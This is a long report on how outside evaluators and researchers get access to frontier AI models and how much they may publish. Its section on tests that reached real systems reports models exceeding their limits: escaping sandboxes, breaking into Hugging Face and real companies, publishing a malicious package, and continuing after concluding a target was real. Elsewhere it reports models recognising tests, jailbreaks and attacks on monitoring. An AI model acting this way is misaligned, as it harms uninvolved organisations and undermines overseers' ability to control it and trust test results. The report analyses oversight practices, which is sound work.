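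In an earlier version of its guide to the programme, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake. Anthropic also warned that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. Neither statement shows whether these errors affect small or unknown applicants more often, and the current guide gives no figures on refusals.

For foreign groups, the US government seems to have been a bigger obstacle than Anthropic. The company expanded Glasswing to more than 15 countries in early June, and the order blocking foreign nationals followed within weeks. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations in September, it said it was working with the government to admit international partners. That month the White House also wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants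 US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A university laboratory in Brazil or Kenya has little reason to expect early access if even an allied government's institute may have to wait.

### Whether studying the model counts

The rules for Anthropic's cybersecurity programme cover people who use Claude to protect or test other systems, and don't list measuring Claude itself as a reason for approval. The doctoral student could apply for Defense Access as an individual researcher, but that tier doesn't cover writing exploits, which is part of what she wants to measure. To apply for Red Team Access, her university would need a team whose main job is attacking systems.

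Even the highest tier wouldn't allow her whole study. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent in every tier, and a test of whether a model helps criminals has to include requests that state a criminal plan. She could measure how well Mythos finds flaws, if Anthropic accepted that use, but not how it responds to someone who says they want to rob a company.

An approved penetration testing firm will learn a lot about Mythos's hacking skills through its ordinary work. It could compare the model's performance with that of its own staff, for example. But if Anthropic still limits members to the uses in their applications, the firm would be wise to ask before running a systematic test. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether members may publish what they learn about the model, and members also accept separate programme terms.

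OpenAI's biology scheme comes slightly closer to covering this research, because its approved uses include "biosafety, biosecurity, and responsible-research activities." A biosecurity institute could argue that these activities include measuring how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. A group that studies AI in general would find it harder to show that biology research fits its mission.

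Anthropic has also found ways to help defenders that don't help people who study models. In August 2026 it argued that giving users direct access poses the greatest risk, and that giving them only a finished product, such as a fix for a flaw, is much safer. It therefore put Mythos inside security tools that return a list of problems and suggested fixes. These tools give a hospital most of what it needs, but they don't let a researcher choose the questions, and testing a model requires at least that.

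In June Anthropic said it would prioritise "safety testers", among other groups, as it expanded Glasswing, but the tiers it introduced in October have no category for them. The programme already has identity checks, monitoring and limits on users, so adding a category for testers would mostly mean deciding what counts as a serious study and who is competent to run it. Until Anthropic does so, researchers whose main aim is to measure Mythos's most dangerous skills will mostly need an invitation to test it before release.

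## Evaluators invited to test before release

Before releasing a major model, the leading developers usually invite a few outside organisations to test it. These evaluators often get a version without safeguards so that they can measure the model's most dangerous capabilities. In return, they promise secrecy, and most let the company check their findings before publication.

### How an invitation works

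OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. Some organisations run their own tests on early versions of a model. Specialists, such as biologists, try the model on tasks from their field and score how much it helps. Others review OpenAI's own tests. For gpt-oss, its open-weight models, OpenAI used further training to find out how dangerous a criminal could make them. It asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few groups outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to repeat it. Their comments changed the final method, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the suggestions it didn't adopt.

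OpenAI's account doesn't mention an application form, so OpenAI would probably need to already know a doctoral student who wants to measure a model's hacking skills. OpenAI offers every tester payment or free credits regardless of the results, and some testers decline.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year and asks them about outside testing. The table gives the terms of that testing for four models, as reported in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

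| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | No safety training or filters; chain of thought where needed | Filters off in the tester's field | No safety training or filters | Unreleased version with full chain of thought |
| Longest continuous access | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
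| Request limits | Above customers' limits, but capped | Above customers' limits, but capped | Above customers' limits, but capped | Not stated |
| Evaluators may publish their pre-release findings | After OpenAI's approval | No such arrangement listed | Not stated | After review and possible redaction |

Evaluators who can read a model's chain of thought may interpret its results differently. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising a test, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so evaluators who saw only the scores would have been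 too reassured.

Evaluators often run out of time. Google's testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave interim findings before launch and finished afterwards. OpenAI's outside testers finished with GPT-5.5 only after the company's own staff were widely using it, whereas Meta's finished before its model reached that stage. The released model can also differ from the one tested. OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of GPT-5.5 and then the final candidate. Google, however, made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests and didn't mention them in the model's summary card.

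Four of the five companies that took part in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) answered its questions about request limits and record-keeping. Anthropic apparently left both blank. OpenAI, Google and xAI gave evaluators higher limits than customers, while the Chinese developer Z.ai set no limits. Limits matter because a model's measured skill can depend on how much text it may use. OpenAI notes that when the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget for a hacking test from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator with a low limit could therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

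Google, xAI and Z.ai answered that they did not log or keep the evaluators' requests or the models' replies. OpenAI offered to keep nothing if the evaluator asked and it was technically possible. Not keeping these records prevents developers from training their next models on the test questions.

### Who controls the report

Outside evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, which then reviews and approves what they publish from their tests. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the contract's terms, unreleased models, their outputs and any work an evaluator produces with them.

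The definition of an unreleased model covers "versions and snapshots." Suppose an evaluator finds that a version of GPT-5.5 without safeguards can plan an attack on a power company. OpenAI doesn't release that version, so on a plain reading the finding stays confidential even after GPT-5.5 goes on sale, unless OpenAI approves publication. Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, ends confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets. OpenAI also said in its survey answers that evaluators need no approval to publish tests they run on the released model, but by then they have lost the main advantage of the invitation.

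OpenAI has a fair reason to check a report that might contain a working attack or a trade secret. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, wrote that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5 report didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. That is good evidence that a company can have the power to approve reports without abusing it. But if a company did block a report, the evaluator might not be free to say so. Company approval also falls short of the AEF-1 standard, under which evaluators control how they present their results.

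### METR's agreement with four companies

In early 2026 METR negotiated better terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR wanted to assess the risk that AI agents inside a company would start running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

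According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on the industry as a whole. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit some reports for approval.

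Because the pilot assessed companies and not a particular new model, no launch date set the deadline. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

The companies still had a lot of control over what became public. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also had a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that added little to its assessment.

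Any company could also withdraw without public disclosure before approving the use of its information, which may be a bigger problem than the redactions. METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to its conclusions, so readers who trust METR can accept the redactions. But they can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to do so.

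METR says it offered these terms partly because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It is funded by donations, though the companies have given it access and tokens. An evaluator that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because a company can withhold access to its next model.

### What government institutes get

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. Both had early access to GPT-5.5 and tested its hacking skills, knowledge of biology and chemistry, and safeguards. Anthropic gave the British institute one unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking tests and another for tests of whether the model behaves as people intend.

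The British institute sometimes gets access to much more than the model itself. OpenAI gave it prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitoring models' chains of thought. Most attackers would have none of this, but it helps the institute find weak points faster. Its specialists found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

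The institutes get this access by agreement with the companies, much as private evaluators do. OpenAI says it "granted" early access while consulting outside experts, and describes the British institute's deeper access as part of a longer-term collaboration. Participation is also voluntary under the US executive order of June 2026, at least formally.

Governments don't need a company's money, and OpenAI lists both institutes, along with METR, as having no financial ties to it. OpenAI also says the two institutes prefer to keep the full findings of some tests private. This is understandable when the findings would help an attacker, but it means other researchers can't check them.

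### Tests that reached real systems

Testing models without safeguards is risky, and it caused damage in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations from a test environment built by Irregular, an outside security firm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's task in each test was to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding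 between Anthropic and Irregular.

In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had continued after reaching the same conclusion.

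The earliest incident happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the incidents until the review in July. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing and that it looked forward to more work with Anthropic (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Staff had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute found that the model hadn't escaped its test environment or caused real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

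Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began its review. It restarted its internal tests first. By August 31 outside evaluators were testing unreleased models again, under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these practices:

- Run the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that can reach only the model's API, and check this before every evaluation.
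- Have the model try to break out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a task can't be completed.
- State the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and word the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet").
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if it goes outside the permitted scope.

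If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong.

These conditions are reasonable because the people whose data Claude reached had not agreed to take part in a test, and live monitoring might have stopped the attacks. But the incidents also show a drawback of keeping no records of evaluators' work. Anthropic found the break-ins only because it had transcripts to search, whereas a developer without records has to rely on the evaluator to notice a break-in.

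### Whether small groups can meet the conditions

The practices apply to hacking tests that outsiders run with their own tools on models with reduced safeguards, so many small groups won't have to follow them. A group that studies political bias or bad medical advice, for example, can carry on as before.

A small security group can probably afford the computing. The 250 short agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2 in the earlier example cost $438, and having a second copy of Fable read each step as it happened would add roughly $250 at the same prices. Anthropic also accepts a monitor based on fixed rules, which would cost much less. Writing clear limits into a prompt costs almost nothing.

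Staff are harder to find. Two or three people may have to build the sandbox, supervise the escape attempts and respond to alerts, all in the few weeks before a launch. They also need rare skills. Even Irregular, which specialises in this work, and Anthropic, which has a large security team, missed an open internet connection for about three months.

The secrecy terms add more work. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. A team of three can hardly restrict information among its members this way. The law firm Neal & Leroy also helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements for its pilot with the four companies. A university's lawyers could do the same for a professor, but the negotiations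 may take longer than the test.

Anthropic could make it easier for small groups to take part by lending them a sandbox that it has already checked. The evaluators would lose some privacy, since the company could watch their tests, but they wouldn't have to build a secure laboratory before their first study. Anthropic's published conditions don't mention equipment or money to help evaluators meet them.

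### The same few names

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 Index lists the outside testers for each company's leading model. The Index draws on survey answers and on system cards, which are reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

| Model | Outside testers named |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, Gray Swan, FAR.AI |
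| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |

Fourteen organisations fill the 19 places in this table. Apollo appears three times, and Irregular, SecureBio and the British institute twice each, so these four fill nearly half the places. None of the fourteen is a university. Of the other five companies in the Index, Z.ai commissioned no outside tests for its model, and the Index found no named testers for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

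Some of the same evaluators appear in later releases. Anthropic names METR in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and in its card for version 5.1 of both models, and it names the British institute in its card for Opus 5. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Across these eight releases, Apollo, METR and the British institute each appear at least three times.

The lists also change little from one model to the next. Google named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis for Gemini 2.5 Pro and again for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the two government institutes had tested its older o3 model. All but METR also tested GPT-5.5, and METR had early access to it.

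OpenAI's explanation is that good outside testing requires specialised expertise, stable funding, rigorous methods and security for sensitive access. METR's response to its invitation to test GPT-5.5 supports the view that capable evaluators are in short supply. METR, the best-known evaluator, declined because it was short of staff time and gave priority to its broader pilot with OpenAI. Using the same evaluators again also lets them compare a new model with the previous one on the same tests.

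Critics reply that the companies have been slow to use existing evaluators. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that many people wrongly believed METR had continuing access to models before release. The criticism is weaker now that companies invite METR much more often and some let evaluators work inside the company, but it suggests that the earlier lack of access was partly the companies' choice.

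The shortage may also sustain itself. A group can't easily show that it can protect an unreleased model until a company trusts it with one, and donors have little reason to pay for a secure laboratory that may never receive a model. Companies could break this cycle by giving newcomers an older model without safeguards, which would be less risky than sharing an unreleased one and would let them test without a launch deadline.

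The table only partly supports the charge that access favours groups close to the companies. Ten organisations appear in it only once, which suggests that newcomers can get access, at least for some subjects. But one of them, Scale AI, tested a model from Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. OpenAI's list of GPT-5.5 evaluators with no material commercial dependence on it also omits Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio, the three private organisations that appear most often in the table.

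## METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have. They are embedded evaluators, meaning members of an outside organisation who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Most outside testers can query one model for a few weeks before its release. Embedded evaluators can also observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

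### From a pledge to an office

The arrangement began with a pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge and argues against it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

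Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies committed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could probably meet that commitment by having an outside evaluator test a single model, so Amodei's pledge better explains why METR has such extensive access.

The October 2026 announcement built on work that METR was already doing at Anthropic. METR had published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. By August 12, weeks before Amodei's essay, METR had started work at Anthropic on a study that it published in November.

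### What METR may see and publish

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Its solution is to show that material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators' tasks include tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

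Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators should know how tests of advanced models can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it thinks it is in training. They shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories. The two organizations defined the categories beforehand, but Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

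In return, the approach to transparency that METR published in October 2026 lets it tell readers whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on what the company removed. This protects readers from mistaking a heavily redacted report for a complete one.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the firm's work and has also tested a model for Meta. Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July.

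Accenture fits the independence criterion awkwardly because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it earns its income by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A report that frightened those customers could cost it far more than the evaluation contract.

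### METR's October review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low as of July. METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on October 20. Anthropic had announced the new access only five days earlier, so METR probably did much of the work under earlier terms.

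METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In the same review, METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

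METR had made a similar criticism of Anthropic in May, when it reviewed an earlier Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small and too vaguely worded, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published separate reviews of the original and the planned changes so readers could see what the criticism had altered.

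### METR's November assessment

In its largest study at Anthropic so far, METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters because a model that helps build a stronger successor could set off progress too fast for people to check. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on test scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

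The data included scores for models that Anthropic never released. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. The access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It relied instead on scores that Anthropic supplied.

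Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

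The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain, partly because other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the guess is right, then on a simple reading Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of twice.

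On the same day, METR published a companion review of another part of the August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

METR's access clearly mattered here because it let METR read the private version of Anthropic's report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But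 METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The public learned this on November 5, about 16 weeks after the July date that the review covers. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it made as much progress in those weeks as it previously would have in about seven months. The speed-up also makes METR's October review less reassuring. If Anthropic's models were safe mainly because they weren't very capable, that protection will end sooner when their capabilities grow twice as fast.

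### What readers can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, since publishing a document that explained which uses of AI had most sped up Anthropic's research could let competitors copy them and worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

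Readers can see METR's estimates, how uncertain METR is about them, and how they change with different methods. They can also compare the broad trend with public test scores for released models. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check the redacted evidence or Anthropic's scores for unreleased models. They also can't properly check the estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up, which METR treats as a guess.

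METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it all together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside evaluators should not require readers to trust their judgement. Cotra accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants the scientists to have enough evidence to form their own views on hard scientific questions. They could then also tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

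Cotra thought METR had nearly met this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and wrote that a careful reader would interpret that report about as well as Cotra did. The same was not true of the November assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz highlights METR's finding that nothing it saw would clearly stop progress from accelerating further, and regrets that Anthropic's redactions affected that part of the report.

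Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both November documents. That right is much broader than the one in the terms announced in October, which limit redactions to predefined categories, so the November redactions don't show how well the October terms will work. A category such as "information that could help competitors" could cover most of what METR finds useful. METR's next reports should show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

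Two changes would help readers without revealing much to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could let a second evaluator examine the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR. It already plans to embed several organisations, so this wouldn't require a new system. It could also put time limits on redactions, since a research method that is secret in November may be common knowledge a year later.

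### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic have both compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, government officials who work inside the largest banks. The table compares the two roles in the United States.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | A government regulator | Anthropic chooses METR |
| Who pays | The regulator, often from fees that banks must pay | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
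| Who can end their access | The regulator, but not the bank | Anthropic or METR |
| What can follow a bad finding | Orders to change, fines, removal of managers | Publication, after any redactions |
| Who sees the findings | Mostly the bank and its regulators | The public, apart from redacted parts |

METR's staff resemble bank examiners in where they work and how much they see, but they lack examiners' power. A bank can't send its examiners home because it dislikes their conclusions, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR in its offices. METR couldn't fine Anthropic or delay a model's release if it found the company breaking its own safety rules. According to an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR's work has grown a great deal since then, but METR still can't give companies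 orders.

Payment is a smaller difference between embedded evaluators and bank examiners than it seems, because banks also pay for much of their own supervision. But banks have to pay regardless of what the examiners find. AI companies could likewise fund evaluators through a compulsory fee, with a government or an independent body deciding who gets the money. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The comparison with bank examiners would be much more accurate if the proposal included evaluators that companies didn't choose and couldn't dismiss.

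Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are usually secret, METR can tell customers, investors and lawmakers what it found, and Anthropic might change its behaviour to avoid embarrassment. But publicity is METR's only real means of pressure, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken an examiner who can issue orders.

### Friends, funders and staff numbers

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges made this criticism in September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms, so it doesn't cover METR's publication rights or its later reports. But most of it is about METR itself.

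Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, but disclosure doesn't make it easier for staff to criticise their friends.

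METR's reviews are good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. In May and October it published harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence, and in November it questioned how the company had described its own speed. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk each time. It may have been right, but a reader can't rule out that a less friendly evaluator would have reached a different conclusion from the same private evidence. An outside review of METR's conflicts of interest would help, and METR could easily afford one.

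Gyges also questions METR's financial independence. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction, but it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens." Gyges argues these are worth millions of dollars. But METR has enough money to buy many tokens for released models, so its need for access is still the greater weakness.

The other financial link is less direct. Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which got funding from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR also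 lists many other supporters, including The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, so this link is weaker evidence of dependence than METR's need for access.

METR's size may be a bigger problem than its funding. Gyges estimates that METR has about 35 staff, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's staff evaluate models. That fraction looks too low, since METR's website lists 25 people as technical staff. If the six people at Anthropic are all technical staff, they make up about a quarter of that group. Placing teams of the same size at three more companies would leave METR with one technical staff member for everything else. Six people can investigate a few important questions inside Anthropic, but they can't monitor the whole company.

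Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Doing so would cause Anthropic some harm, because Amodei made the pledge publicly and journalists would ask why METR had left. But METR's staff know that they could lose their access if they upset the company. Anthropic would reduce that pressure by committing in writing to a fixed term and to explaining publicly any decision to end it early.

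### How another group could earn the same access

METR has more money than most evaluators. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, which will pay for a wide range of research as well as its work at Anthropic. An embedded team alone would cost far less. If each person cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, a university group could place six people at Anthropic for a year for $1.5 million. That is about 2% of what METR raised, and a large research grant could cover it.

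A small group would find it harder to prove that it deserves the access. It could follow METR's path, since most of METR's early steps needed few people. The group could start by reviewing one of Anthropic's public Risk Reports. METR had private material for its reviews, but a good statistician could spot a poorly designed survey in the public version. The group could then propose a short project for one person, like METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring, and ask for deeper access if the results were useful. Publishing its methods and evidence at each step would let other scientists vouch for its work.

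A small team should also specialise. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. A small team is unlikely to match METR's knowledge of AI agents, but it might know more about medical advice, for instance, or how models behave in Swahili. Anthropic could place one or two such specialists alongside METR's team.

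Security is a greater obstacle. METR (2026) reports two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, thieves stole an API key and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A group with a tenth of METR's budget would face many of the same attackers once it held a developer's secrets.

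Working inside Anthropic could make it easier for a small group like METR's team to protect sensitive material. Anthropic supplied the team with equipment and a workspace, so they could leave the material on the company's machines instead of building their own secure systems. But Anthropic might be able to see the evaluators' notes and drafts, which could make the evaluators more cautious about what they wrote down.

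Anthropic still decides which outside evaluators to embed, and it said in September that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report. Its choices so far partly support the criticism that access favours well-funded groups and those close to the company. METR is well funded and close to Anthropic, and Accenture is one of the world's largest consulting firms. But METR also has more relevant experience than almost anyone else, and Hugging Face would be a less familiar partner. Anthropic already tells security firms exactly what evidence they need to get the Red Team version of Mythos. If it did the same for embedded evaluators, a university group could see which requirements it didn't meet and raise money to meet them.

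## OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The programme OpenAI announced on November 16 is much more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each studies an agreed part of OpenAI's work, and Transluce has said publicly that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

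In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI described the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Those commitments are much weaker than the promise, so OpenAI can meet them without keeping it. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

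### Apollo's case for working inside

Apollo had argued for this kind of access in September. In its view, tests of a model's final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why late tests are not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Apollo found with GPT-5.5.

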